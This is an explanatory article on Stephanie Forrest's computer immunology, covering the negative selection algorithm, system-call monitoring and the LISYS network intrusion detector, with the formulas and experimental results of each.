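# Stephanie Forrest's computer immunology: telling self from nonself in computer security

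## The analogy between immune systems and computer defence

Computer immunology is an approach to computer security modelled on how an animal's body resists infection. The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest developed it with several colleagues in the 1990s, mostly at the University of New Mexico. They proposed that a defence program should learn what belongs on a computer, which they called self, and raise an alarm about anything else, which they called nonself. Most protective software of the period worked from a list of known threats instead. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) described negative selection, an algorithm that copies one step in how the body makes immune cells. In *Computer Immunology*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997) argued more broadly that the immune system could serve as a model for organising computer defence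 as a whole.

### Forrest, Perelson and the string models

The security work grew out of an attempt to model biology. Alan Perelson, the second author of the 1994 paper, is a theoretical immunologist with degrees in electrical engineering and biophysics who joined Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1974, according to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *Alan Perelson*. Forrest held a fellowship at Los Alamos in 1989 and began visiting the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, the same year, according to the institute's profile *Stephanie Forrest*. Forrest and Beauchemin (2007), in *Computer immunology*, credit Perelson with introducing Forrest to immunology.

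Perelson also brought a drastically simplified model of how immune cells recognise foreign molecules. In the body, a receptor on an immune cell sticks to a foreign molecule when their shapes and electric charges fit. In 1986 Perelson, Farmer and Packard replaced this chemistry with strings, which are rows of symbols, usually 0s and 1s. One string stands for the receptor and another for the molecule, and a rule that compares them position by position decides whether they bind. Forrest and Beauchemin acknowledge that this ignores nearly all the physical detail, but it lets a computer simulate a great many binding events quickly. They report that such models can be surprisingly accurate when compared with experiments.

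Forrest first used the strings to model biology. In *Genetic Algorithms and the Immune System* (1991), Forrest and Perelson asked whether the genes for immune receptors had evolved to encode the common features of pathogens, the organisms that cause disease. Their simulation tested 512 antibody strings against 16,384 strings for foreign molecules, each 64 bits long. In *Using Genetic Algorithms to Explore Pattern Recognition in the Immune System* (1993), Forrest, Javornik and colleagues studied how a model of this kind learns to recognise patterns. Because the model represents recognising a microbe as matching strings, very little in it is specific to biology. A program stored on a disk is also a string of bits, so the same approach can readily be adapted to protecting files.

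In *Learning from the Immune System*, a later commentary for the Santa Fe Institute Press, Somayaji calls the 1994 paper the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. He considers it foundational both for the research it inspired and for showing how much work remains between computer science and immunology. Somayaji wrote the 1997 essay with two coauthors, so he is judging as an insider, though his second reason is a sober one.

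### Virus detectors in 1994

The practical problem was the computer virus, code that attaches itself to a program and copies itself into others when that program runs. Forrest and colleagues sorted the commercial virus detectors of 1994 into activity monitors, signature scanners and file authentication programs.

An activity monitor checks running software for actions typical of viruses, such as a program's attempt to install itself in memory as part of the operating system. Polk and Bassham (1992), in *A Guide to the Selection of Anti-Virus Tools and Techniques*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned that legitimate programs perform some of the same actions and that some viruses could switch the monitor off.

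A signature scanner searches files for short sequences of bytes that occur in known viruses. Polk and Bassham thought well of scanners because an up-to-date one could reliably detect more than 95 per cent of infections at any given time, it named the virus, and an ordinary user could run it. But somebody has to capture and analyse a virus before a scanner can look for it. Jeffrey Kephart, who worked on viruses at IBM, described this process in 1994. A human expert took the virus apart, which could take hours or days, and chose a signature of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that legitimate software was unlikely to contain. The vendor then sent out an update. Kephart, in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, put the known viruses for the DOS operating system at about 2,000, with two or three new ones appearing each day. Updates typically went out monthly, and many customers ran software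 more than a year old. Until a scanner was updated, it could catch a new virus only if the virus happened to resemble an older one.

File authentication is a form of change detection, which checks whether stored data differ from a trusted earlier state. The usual tool computes a checksum (a short number derived from a file's contents) while the file is clean, then recomputes it later and compares the two. A virus has to modify programs to spread, so this method needs no list of viruses. The 1994 algorithm is also a change-detection method and, like the others, depends on a guarantee that the data were clean at the start.

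Anomaly detection is broader than change detection and flags whatever departs from a learned record of normal data or behaviour. It can cover things that have no single correct state, such as a running program's activity or network traffic. Both methods can catch an attack that nobody has seen before.

Any detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm about something legitimate, and a false negative is a missed intrusion. Polk and Bassham judged that a properly run change detector should have no false negatives, but it would have many false positives because some programs store their settings inside their own files and programmers often recompile their software. Scanners made fewer errors overall but could not detect new viruses.

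### How the body recognises what is foreign

The 1994 algorithm draws on a small part of immunology. An antigen is foreign material, usually protein, to which the immune system can respond. Cells break proteins into short chains of amino acids called peptides. T cells, a type of white blood cell, recognise these peptides through receptors on their surface. A partly random genetic process produces the receptors, so the body can make receptors for peptides it has never encountered. Some receptors will also fit the body's own peptides, and a T cell with such a receptor could turn the immune system against healthy tissue.

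The thymus, the organ in which T cells mature, deals with this danger. The body's own proteins circulate through it, and immature T cells that bind to them die. The rest may mature and leave to patrol the body. Immunologists call this negative selection. Forrest and colleagues noted in 1997 that only about 2 per cent of the T cells that enter the thymus mature, although nobody knew how much of the loss was due to negative selection and how much to other tests the cells must pass.

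The thymus is an attractive model for designers of virus detectors because it works from samples of self alone. It needs no catalogue of diseases, yet the T cells that leave it can recognise much of what is foreign to the body.

### The argument of the 1997 essay

In 1997, Forrest and colleagues started from the premise that a computer's defence, like an immune system, has to tell self from dangerous nonself. In a computer, nonself might be an unauthorised user, a virus, a Trojan horse (a program with a concealed harmful function) or corrupted data. The task is hard in the body partly because self and nonself are made of the same building blocks, chiefly proteins. Forrest has kept to this premise, saying in ASU Now's *Protecting U.S. elections against attack* (2019) that the immune system faces "roughly the same problem" as cybersecurity.

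The next premise of Forrest and her colleagues was that the immune system works with very limited resources. By the estimates they cited, it must be able to detect as many as 10<sup>16</sup> different patterns, while the body has only about 10<sup>5</sup> genes to build the immune system and everything else. No organ directs the defence. Cells detect, multiply and die in response to what they meet locally, and the system can survive losing many of them, or even the whole spleen. The researchers concluded from this that its organisation was worth copying.

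Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) wrote in a companion paper, *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, that conventional security assumes a correctly specified policy, correctly written programs and correctly configured machines. They argued that all three assumptions are false in practice because vendors, administrators and users change their systems continually. The essay leaves this premise mostly unstated. A defence for such conditions has to work even when parts of it are faulty, much as the immune system makes mistakes but still keeps most people alive for more than 70 years.

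The analogy can make the immune system's organisation a good candidate for imitation, but it can hardly do more. It also depends on the claim, which Somayaji and colleagues present as a belief, that the immune system succeeds largely because of how it is organised. Much of its success may come from the number of immune cells and from the body's ability to grow new ones, an ability computers lack. Forrest and colleagues came close to saying this when they wrote that they found it difficult to imagine truly distributed protection without components that replicate, or without some imitation of the chemical signals that control an immune response.

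### Five properties worth copying

The essay names five features of immune systems that computer security mostly lacked, one of which is protection in several layers. A pathogen meets the skin, then unfavourable temperature and acidity, then inflammation, and finally the adaptive response, in which T cells and other white blood cells target the particular invader. Many computer systems had a single boundary and trusted everything inside it. The essay gives the example of a system that encrypts its data but cannot detect when somebody has broken the encryption.

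Detection in the body is also distributed, with no centre whose failure would disable it. The counterpart in computer defence is a set of small detectors spread over many programs or machines, each able to raise an alarm without contacting a server.

The third property is that each individual has a unique set of detectors, so a pathogen that evades one person's immune system will not necessarily evade another's. Thousands of computers, however, may run identical software with identical protection, so an attacker who gets past one can get past them all. Forrest and colleagues proposed giving each site its own detectors, or even its own version of the software.

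The immune system can also detect threats it has never seen before. It responds slowly to a new infection, by evolving cells specialised for it, and quickly to a repeated one, from memory. Signature scanners had a similar memory but could not respond to new threats. Forrest and her colleagues acknowledged that anomaly detection systems and cryptographic checksums already did better at this.

The last property is imperfect detection. Receptors match antigens only approximately and miss some, but many imperfect detectors can together form a reliable system using few resources. Suppose a new virus has an even chance of getting past any one machine, and the machines' detectors are independent. Its chance of getting past ten machines in a row is then about one in a thousand. The same reasoning led the authors to tolerate false negatives more readily than false positives, since the next layer may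 catch a threat that one layer misses, whereas every added layer brings its own false alarms.

Forrest and colleagues acknowledged in 1994 that varying the defences from site to site somewhat raises the chance of intrusion at any single site. Variety among immune systems protects a population, which can survive the loss of some individuals, but the owner of a computer that is broken into may not accept that loss. If nine machines miss an intrusion and a tenth detects it, the alarm helps the other nine only if somebody acts on it.

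Forrest and her colleagues knew that little of this was new to security engineers. They described some of the properties as familiar but seldom implemented successfully, and offered the immune system as an example of how to combine them.

### Where the analogy gives way

Somayaji and colleagues thought the most important difference between immune systems and computer security was probably confidentiality, because an immune system has no secrets to protect. They listed five concerns of computer security: confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability and correctness. The immune system serves only survival, which corresponds mainly to integrity and availability. A thief can do serious harm by copying a file through an ordinary account without altering anything, and the body offers no model for this kind of harm.

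The second difference is more central to the proposal. A body's chemistry stays much the same for life, whereas a computer's self changes legitimately whenever someone edits a file, installs a program or picks up a new habit. Kephart, who was designing a separate immune-inspired system at IBM, drew a harsher conclusion from this than Forrest did. He argued that the real task in both cases is to separate the harmful from the benign. The body can settle for the easier task of rejecting everything unfamiliar, because rejecting a harmless foreign substance rarely hurts it. On a computer, a false positive can lead a user to erase good software or abandon protection altogether, and may do more damage than the virus.

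In Kephart's design, an unexplained change only triggered an investigation. The system tried to get the suspected virus to infect decoy programs, extracted a signature from the infected decoys, and would eventually warn neighbouring machines. *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart and colleagues, 1995) described this system as a prototype. Immunologists have also disputed the self/nonself model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* traces the model's dominance to the late 1970s and describes later challenges to it, such as danger theory, which ties the immune response to signs of damage.

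The third difficulty is deciding what a computer immune system should inspect, because nothing in a computer clearly corresponds to the peptides that the body's immune system recognises. A computer vision system receives light, just as an eye does, but a computer immune system never handles proteins. Forrest and colleagues listed candidates ranging from network packets and patterns of memory access to the way a person types. Any choice would miss some threats, just as an immune system that recognises peptides cannot protect anyone from radiation.

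Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji answered these objections by arguing that the analogy's success depends on finding the correct level of abstraction, which keeps only what matters for processing information. They cared more about sound principles than about an obvious resemblance to biology. This is a fair answer to the complaint that computers lack organs such as the thymus, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know beforehand which features are essential. Somayaji and colleagues also warned that imitating biology could import assumptions that suit bodies but not machines. In their essay, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji modelled peptides as short sequences of system calls and binding as string matching. System calls are the requests a running program makes to the operating system. They added that many other choices were possible and that they hoped to try some of them.

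## The negative selection algorithm of 1994

The 1994 algorithm applied string matching to a simple kind of self, a stored file that should not change. Forrest and colleagues proposed to detect changes to the file with a set of strings that match nothing in it. They admitted that this might look unpromising, because far more strings lie outside a file than inside it. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings, and a small program contains a few hundred of them.

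The algorithm has two phases. In the first, the program cuts the file into strings of equal length, which together make up self. It then generates random strings of the same length and compares each with the self strings. It discards any that match, much as the thymus destroys T cells that bind to the body's own proteins, and keeps the rest as detectors. Forrest and colleagues called this step censoring. In the second phase, the program repeatedly compares the detectors with the file, for instance as a background task. No detector matched the original file, so a match means the file has changed.

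If a match required identical strings, each detector would match only one of the 4.3 billion possible strings. Forrest and colleagues therefore used a looser rule from theoretical immunology, called r-contiguous matching. Two strings of equal length match under this rule if they have the same symbols in at least r adjacent positions. The smaller r is, the more strings each detector matches.

Their example uses a 16-bit file and sets r at 2. Dividing the file into four-bit pieces gives the self strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. Suppose the first three random candidates are 1000, 1100 and 1101. The program rejects 1000 because it agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, and 1100 because it agrees with 0000 in the last two. The candidate 1101 agrees with 1011 in the first and last positions, but these are not adjacent. It doesn't agree with any other self string in two adjacent positions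 either, so it becomes a detector.

If 0011 in the file changes to 0001, the detector matches the new string in its last two positions and raises an alarm. If 0011 changes to 0010 instead, it raises no alarm. Of the twelve possible nonself strings, 1101 matches eight and misses 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010. These four strings are holes, nonself strings that no permitted detector can match. Generating more candidates would not help, because 1101 is the only four-bit string that survives censoring against this file.

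### How many detectors, and how many candidates

The mathematics also came from immunology. Forrest and colleagues took it from a 1993 paper in which De Boer and Perelson asked how diverse an immune system should be. It starts from the match probability p, the chance that two random strings match. For strings of length l over an alphabet of m symbols,

p ≈ m<sup>−r</sup> × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

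The first factor is the chance that two strings agree in r given positions. The bracket accounts for where a run of agreement can begin, which is either at the start of the string, giving the 1, or at any of l − r later positions. For a later position, the formula also requires the strings to disagree just before it, which has probability (m − 1)/m, so that one long run is not counted several times. Most of the experiments used 32-bit strings with r = 8, for which the formula gives 13/256, or 0.0508, and the exact value is 0.0502. One detector therefore covers about a twentieth of all strings.

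The failure probability F is the chance that a set of detectors misses a random nonself string. If D detectors miss independently of one another,

F = (1 − p)<sup>D</sup>, which gives D ≈ −ln F / p when p is small

For a target of F = 0.1, this rounds up to 46 detectors, which have a predicted failure probability of 0.094. Neither formula includes the size of self. Forrest and colleagues concluded that a detector set need not grow with the data and that the method could protect very large data sets efficiently.

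Self does affect the cost of finding the detectors. A candidate survives only if it matches none of the S self strings, which has probability (1 − p)<sup>S</sup>. The number of candidates C that the program must generate is therefore

C = D / (1 − p)<sup>S</sup>

With 128 self strings, about one candidate in 730 survives, so the program must generate about 33,600 candidates to find 46 detectors. The number of candidates needed doubles with every 13 or 14 strings added to self, which is a serious problem because 128 strings of 32 bits amount to only 512 bytes. For 655 random strings, about the size of a very small DOS program, the same settings would require about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> candidates.

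Checking takes much less computation than generating detectors, because comparing 46 detectors with 128 self strings requires only 5,888 comparisons for a complete pass. Forrest and colleagues saw some merit in this imbalance. To hide a change to the file, an intruder would have to generate new detectors to fit the altered version, which they thought virtually impossible if the originals had taken a supercomputer to produce. The file also protects the detectors, since an altered detector will probably match something in self. But this reasoning holds only if the intruder replaces detectors. Someone able to write to the detector file could delete the few that match the altered strings, and the matching process would not reveal that they were missing.

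The group had treated the computation needed to generate detectors as an advantage, but two years later D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman called it a weakness in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* and introduced faster methods. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, reported a "severe scaling problem" when they tried the algorithm on real network traffic. Immunologists use the same relation for T cells. According to *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, the number of different T cells required before selection is very sensitive to the diversity of self and much less sensitive to the chance that a pathogen escapes detection. The body can tolerate discarding so many cells because it makes and tests them in parallel.

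Choosing a matching rule with p close to 1/S keeps C down without a new algorithm. About 37 per cent of candidates then survive whatever the size of self, and a target of F = 0.1 requires only about six candidates per self string. But it also requires about 2.3 detectors per self string, so the detector set now grows in proportion to the data. In their 1997 essay, Forrest and colleagues put the number of detectors at the same order of magnitude as the size of self, but called this a gross simplification.

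A fixed number of detectors cannot protect a self set of unlimited size. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, treated a detector set as an encoded description of self and asked how much information it must hold. They found that for random binary data, D must be at least S × log<sub>2</sub>(1/F) / l, whatever the matching rule. By this bound, 46 detectors of 32 bits cannot achieve a failure probability of 0.1 for more than about 440 random self strings. The 1994 formula does not include this limit because it assumes that the detectors are independent.

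### Random strings, compiled programs and a virus

The first experiment tested the formulas on random data. For each size of self from 8 to 128 strings, Forrest and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with 32-bit strings and r = 8. In each trial they generated self at random and drew candidates until they had 46 detectors. They then replaced one self string with a random string and checked whether any detector matched it. The predicted failure probability was 0.094 for every size of self.

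| Self strings | Candidates predicted | Candidates needed (mean) | Measured failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 69 | 0.085 |
| 32 | 239 | 240 | 0.099 |
| 64 | 1,243 | 1,253 | 0.124 |
| 96 | 6,458 | 6,618 | 0.130 |
| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 | 0.157 |

The candidate counts stay within about 4 per cent of the predictions. Forrest and colleagues reported close agreement for the failure rates too, but this seems overstated. At 128 self strings the detectors missed 15.7 per cent of changes, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the predicted and observed rates. D'haeseleer and colleagues later offered a better explanation. As self grows, fewer strings survive censoring, and detectors chosen from this smaller pool are no longer independent. Several detectors cover the same nonself strings, while other nonself strings go uncovered.

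The second experiment used real programs and a larger alphabet. Forrest and colleagues compiled C programs for the SPARC processor, translated the result into processor instructions and wrote each instruction as one of 104 symbols. This gave 37 self strings of 32 symbols each. With so many symbols, they could set r at 1, so a detector matched any string that had the same symbol in at least one position.

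They then modified the program in several ways. Adding a short loop to the source code shifted all the instructions after it, which altered most of the later strings. Two detectors caught this change in 74 per cent of 50 trials. They considered a change of 24 symbols at the end of the code the most realistic imitation of a virus. It went undetected in 18 per cent of 100 trials with eight detectors, and in none with 32.

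A change to a single symbol was much harder to detect. Fifty detectors caught it 38 per cent of the time, and 100 caught it 76 per cent of the time. The other 31 symbols in the altered string still came from self, and censoring had removed every detector that matched them. Only the altered position could produce a match, and roughly one detector in a hundred had the right symbol there.

In the last experiment they generated detectors from a clean DOS file, more.com, which contained 655 strings of 32 bits, then infected the file with a real virus called Timid and tested the infected copy. With r = 9, two detectors caught the infection in 73 per cent of trials, and ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials. With r = 13, where each detector matches far fewer strings, the same result took 125 detectors.

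Ten detectors with r = 9 would catch a single random string only about 22 per cent of the time. They caught Timid much more often because the virus overwrites the first five bytes of a file and appends about 300 more. This added about 76 nonself strings, and a match with any one of them was enough. If these strings had behaved like independent random ones, two detectors would have missed the virus in about 2 per cent of trials, but they missed it in 27 per cent.

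The real file also required far fewer candidates than random data would. Finding ten detectors for 655 random strings with r = 9 would take more than 100 million candidates according to the formula, but finding them for more.com took 7,274 on average. Forrest and colleagues attributed such differences to regularities in real programs, which they had not yet investigated. The strings in more.com presumably resemble one another and so rule out many of the same candidates.

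The virus result is encouraging but narrow. No misses in 100 trials is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent, and the detailed figures cover only one virus and one file. Forrest and colleagues tested two other files but did not print the results, and the 1997 essay mentions similar success with viruses that infect the code a computer runs at start-up. None of the three experiments could measure false positives, because self never changed legitimately. The 1994 paper described practical use against viruses as an open problem.

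### Sharing the detectors among sites

Forrest and colleagues considered distribution the algorithm's main advantage. If N sites have independent detector sets and each site has a chance F of missing an intrusion, the chance that all of them miss it is F<sup>N</sup>. With five detectors at each of ten sites, the chance that at least one site detects a given random change is about 92 per cent. A single site needs 46 detectors to do about as well.

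The comparison holds only if the same intrusion appears at all ten sites. Five detectors at one site catch a single random change only about 23 per cent of the time, so an intruder targeting one machine would usually escape detection. Even an intrusion that reaches all ten sites would, on average, set off alarms at only two or three. The total number of detectors hardly changes, but each site does a smaller share of the work.

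For the SPARC programs, Forrest and colleagues calculated the failure rate for five sites by raising the rate at one site to the fifth power, but their experiments did not test this arrangement. By this calculation, the 62 per cent failure rate of 50 detectors against a one-symbol change would fall to 9 per cent. The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, but D'haeseleer and colleagues pointed out that sites with the same matching rule have the same holes.

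Distributing detectors for nonself still has an advantage over distributing a list of self. Forrest and Beauchemin explained in 2007 that a detector for nonself can work alone, because one match is enough to reveal an anomaly. If ten machines each held a tenth of the list of self strings, a machine that failed to find a string in its own part would have to query the other nine before it could raise an alarm.

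### Changes that go unnoticed

The algorithm detects strings that should not be there, so it cannot detect that strings are missing. If an intruder removes whole strings from a program, such as those containing a password check, every remaining string still belongs to self. A cut that does not fall on string boundaries would shift the text after it and probably cause an alarm, but the intruder may be able to choose where to cut.

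If a virus is already in the file when the program generates the detectors, its strings count as part of self, and censoring removes every detector that matches them. Because legitimate changes can also set off alarms, Forrest and colleagues recommended the method for fairly stable data.

They also described a way to defeat the algorithm. It treats self as an unordered collection, so a virus assembled entirely from strings already in the file, in a different order, would go undetected. They thought such a virus would be very difficult to write, but as a precaution they proposed that each site cut its files into strings of a different length, so that few pieces of code would count as self at every site. Similarly, people differ in the molecules that present peptides to T cells, so each person's T cells may encounter different peptides from the same protein. But this precaution, too, protects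 a group of machines better than it protects a single machine whose string length the intruder knows.

### Why not use checksums?

People often asked the group why anyone should use detectors when a checksum already detects changes to a stored file. D'haeseleer and colleagues replied in 1997 that a checksum is a special case of their method, in which self is a single object, the whole file, and the stored checksum is the only detector. With many strings and many detectors, the general method can divide the checking among machines and show which string has changed. It can also ignore small changes, whereas a checksum is meant to detect a change of even one bit.

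The reply is fair as a matter of definition, but it does not make the 1994 algorithm a good substitute for a checksum. According to the same paper's analysis, a checksum of l bits misses a random change with probability 2<sup>−l</sup>, which for 32 bits is about one in 4.3 billion. The 46 detectors of the first experiment take up 1,472 bits and miss about one random change in ten. A well-designed checksum also nearly always reveals deleted or reordered strings. An administrator who wants to know which part of a file has changed can store a separate checksum for each part.

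Tolerance of small changes is a doubtful benefit for a program file, because altering one instruction can disable a safeguard. The algorithm also misses whichever changes its detectors happen not to cover, whether or not they are harmless.

In 1996, D'haeseleer and colleagues in Forrest's group conceded that conventional methods may be more appropriate where security requires checking every string against every detector, and that spot checks may be unacceptable where a single missed change could be fatal. In the 1997 essay, Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that efficient change detection already existed for cryptographic uses. They expected their algorithm to be more useful for noisy or changing data, such as the behaviour of running programs.

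## Deciding what counts as self: files, running programs and network connections

A stored file is a convenient choice of self because it has one correct state, but protecting files prevents little of what can go wrong on a computer. Forrest and Beauchemin pointed out in 2007 that nobody uses most of the code and data on a disk, and that a virus does no damage until it runs. They thought it was more efficient to watch programs as they run or data as it crosses a network. Forrest's group was monitoring running programs by 1996 and network connections a few years later.

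Behaviour is harder to define than a file because so much of it changes legitimately. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* that if the definition of self is too narrow, legitimate changes cause false positives, and if it is too broad, it includes some intrusions, which the detector then misses.

### Choosing what to monitor

In their 2008 retrospective, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji wrote that anomaly detection depends on finding a characteristic that stays stable during legitimate use but that attacks disturb. The record of normal behaviour also has to be compact, so that a monitor can consult it while the program is running. Compactness matters for detection too, because if normal use eventually produced every possible pattern, nothing would count as abnormal.

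Most earlier anomaly detectors built profiles of users, and critics complained that these detectors had high false-positive rates because people behave erratically. Forrest's group instead monitored privileged processes, which are running programs with an administrator's powers over the machine, such as the server that delivers email. These programs repeat a limited set of tasks, outsiders can reach many of them through the network, and an intruder who subverts one can take control of the computer. The group acknowledged in 1996 that an intruder who logs in with a stolen password is hard to detect this way, since no privileged program has to misbehave.

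A program has to make system calls to do damage, so Forrest's group chose to record those calls. Fink, Levitt and Ko had already monitored the system calls of privileged programs, but they worked from a formal specification of what each program was allowed to do. Forrest's group instead recorded what a program did when nothing was wrong.

### System-call monitoring

During training, the monitor slides a fixed-length window along a trace, the list of system calls in the order the program made them, and stores every different sequence that appears in the window. Later it slides the same window along a new trace and counts the sequences missing from its record.

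In the 1997 essay, Forrest and colleagues illustrated this with a trace of seven calls and a window of three. `open` opens a file, `read` reads from it, and `mmap` maps a file into memory. The normal trace is `open`, `read`, `mmap`, `mmap`, `open`, `read`, `mmap`. In the altered trace, `mmap` replaces the second `read`.

| Window | Normal trace | Altered trace | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
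| 1 | open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | yes |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap | read, mmap, mmap | yes |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open | mmap, mmap, open | yes |
| 4 | mmap, open, read | mmap, open, mmap | no |
| 5 | open, read, mmap | open, mmap, mmap | no |

The normal trace contains four different sequences, because the fifth window repeats the first. The altered trace has two mismatches in five windows, or 40 per cent. A single changed call can cause as many mismatches as there are calls in a window.

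The group's real records used windows of six calls. They left out the arguments, the details that accompany each call, so a record shows that a program opened a file but not which file. The group built the record for sendmail, a mail server, by sending it 112 artificial messages chosen to exercise its normal functions. This produced 891 different sequences. The file-transfer server ftpd produced 663, and the printing program lpr produced 182. Unix had about 180 system calls, which allow about 34 trillion sequences of six, although no single program could generate more than a tiny fraction of them.

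These small records separated programs well. When the group compared one program's record with a normal trace of a different program, 40 to 80 per cent of the sequences were mismatches. The figures in the 1996 paper are lower, at about 5 to 32 per cent for other programs compared with sendmail, probably because the group was then storing pairs of calls a fixed distance apart instead of whole sequences. One unfamiliar call causes a mismatch in every sequence that contains it but in only some of the pairs.

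Intrusions generally produced mismatches in 1 to 20 per cent of a trace. The rest matched because a subverted program still does much of its ordinary work. The mismatches come in bursts, so the group also counted mismatches among the most recent 20 calls, which makes a burst easy to see.

Neither comparison measured false positives. In 1996 the group had kept adding sequences to sendmail's record until its test mail produced no mismatches, which meant the test mail could not cause a false alarm. Measuring false positives requires live use. For *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour from both test runs and live use. The 1997 essay had already reported a live trial of lpr, in which the record grew from 171 sequences after one month to 354 after four. Most of the new sequences came from network errors on busy machines.

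If an administrator had frozen that record after the first month, the 183 new sequences that appeared over the next three months, about two a day, would all have counted as mismatches. They would have raised fewer than 183 alarms, because one network error can create several new sequences at once and a monitor can wait for a burst of mismatches before raising an alarm. But such an error would probably still raise an alarm, since it is likely to produce a burst. Letting the record keep growing avoids repeated alarms about the same error, at the risk of recording an intrusion as normal.

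In a later trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lpr's record grew quickly and then levelled off. Only 29 per cent of its sequences also appeared in the record from the University of New Mexico. Forrest and colleagues welcomed this variety because an attacker who has the program's source code still does not know what is normal at a particular site. But it also prevents vendors from shipping a finished record with the program, so each site has to build its own and will get false alarms if it collects too little data.

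Other researchers avoided the learning period by working out the permitted sequences from the program's code. This rules out false positives but makes self much broader. Attacks often use code that normal use rarely reaches, such as a debugging feature left on by mistake. A record of actual use would show such activity as abnormal.

Some of the anomalies the group detected were faults, including failed print jobs and mail forwarded in a loop. Forrest and colleagues counted detecting these faults as a benefit, though someone looking only for intruders would consider them false positives. Attackers can evade the method by making an intrusion imitate the program's normal behaviour.

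The system-call monitor stores normal patterns and looks up each new sequence among them, whereas the 1994 algorithm uses negative selection, storing strings that match nothing normal. The 1997 essay presents the two methods as separate examples and expresses a hope of combining them. The success of system-call monitoring is therefore not evidence for the 1994 algorithm, even though the 2008 retrospective calls such monitoring the most mature application of biological principles to computer security. The monitor draws on a more general idea from immunology, that of recognising self by short fragments, as the body does with peptides.

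### LISYS: negative selection on a network

Hofmeyr designed LISYS, the Lightweight Intrusion Detection System, to protect a local network, and it served as a test of negative selection. Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Immunity by Design* defines self as the set of connections that normally occur between pairs of computers. Each connection is represented by a string of 49 bits. Eight bits identify the local computer, 32 give the address of the other computer, one records the direction and eight identify the service, such as file transfer. Detectors are strings of the same length, and r, the number of consecutive bits that must agree for a match, is 12. By the 1994 formula, one detector matches about one random string in 210, and the 100 detectors on a single machine together match about 38 per cent of random strings.

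The 1994 algorithm checked its detectors once against a stored file and discarded any that matched. LISYS has no complete copy of self, so it tests new detectors on live traffic. Each computer keeps generating random detectors and deletes any that match a connection during a trial period, which Forrest and Beauchemin give as two days. New detectors gradually replace older ones, so the definition of normal can follow changes in the network. If an attack occurred during the trial, LISYS would delete the new detectors that could catch it. Hofmeyr and Forrest accepted this risk because they expected attacks to be rare and older detectors to be already active.

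A detector that survives the trial raises an alarm only when its match count reaches an activation threshold, set at 10 in the first tests. The count falls back over time. A single odd connection therefore raises no alarm, but a burst of similar ones can. An attack from many machines might match a different detector each time, so LISYS temporarily lowers the threshold on a computer whenever another detector there begins to match.

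After an alarm, a human operator has about a day to confirm that something is wrong. If the operator does nothing, LISYS treats the alarm as false and deletes the detector that raised it. A confirmed detector can become a memory detector, which lasts indefinitely and needs only one match to raise an alarm. Hofmeyr and Forrest asked operators to confirm real attacks rather than report false alarms, partly because an intruder could forge false-alarm reports and train the system to ignore an attack. Confirming attacks also takes less work, since false alarms are more common. However, if an operator overlooks a genuine alarm, the system loses a useful detector.

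The first tests used 50 days of traffic from 50 machines at the University of New Mexico. In the final week, 137 new kinds of connection appeared, about four times each, so a system that flagged every occurrence would have raised 78 false alarms a day. Without the threshold and confirmation, LISYS raised 74 a day. The threshold cut this to eight, and confirmation cut it to four. Udell (2002), in *Security, immunology, and health*, cited a talk by Hofmeyr that put the figure at fewer than two a day.

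These figures cover only the steadier traffic, because Hofmeyr and Forrest had first removed about a third of the connections. Those included connections to web servers, which deal with new computers all the time and so have no stable normal pattern. The detection results come from only eight incidents, seven of them real and mostly probes for weaknesses. LISYS detected seven of the eight, and all eight when each machine rearranged the bits in its own way.

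### A second evaluation of LISYS

Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, tested LISYS on 62 days of traffic from 17 machines in their own laboratory, to which they added five attacks. They compared it with a much simpler program that memorised every distinct connection packet from the first 30 days and flagged anything else. The simpler program caught 97.7 per cent of the attack packets but raised 101.7 false positives a day. LISYS averaged 61.4 per cent and 4.1 false positives a day over 120 runs.

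| Attack | Attack packets | Runs in which LISYS flagged at least one (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall attack | 12 | 1 |
| Probe for particular services | 27 | 99 |
| Probe of remote-login services | 56 | 83 |
| Denial of service | 284 | 119 |
| Attack on a file-transfer server | 576 | 109 |

The last two attacks made up 90 per cent of the attack packets, so the 61.4 per cent mostly reflects how LISYS did on them. LISYS almost always missed the firewall attack, which is unsurprising because the attack had only 12 packets and the threshold was now 100 matches. Glickman and colleagues had raised the threshold from 10 and lengthened the trial of new detectors from four days to 20. They chose these settings using data that included attacks, and acknowledged that this limits what the results can predict about another network.

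They then added LISYS's other mechanisms to the memorising program. With human confirmation and approximate matching, it caught 80 to 98 per cent of attack packets and raised around 20 false positives a day. They preferred this to LISYS wherever an operator could tolerate that many. They also simplified LISYS, keeping its set of detectors fixed and using the same arrangement of bits on every machine, until the two programs performed almost alike. LISYS kept a small advantage, which they attributed to its negative detectors, possibly because each detector keeps its own count of matches.

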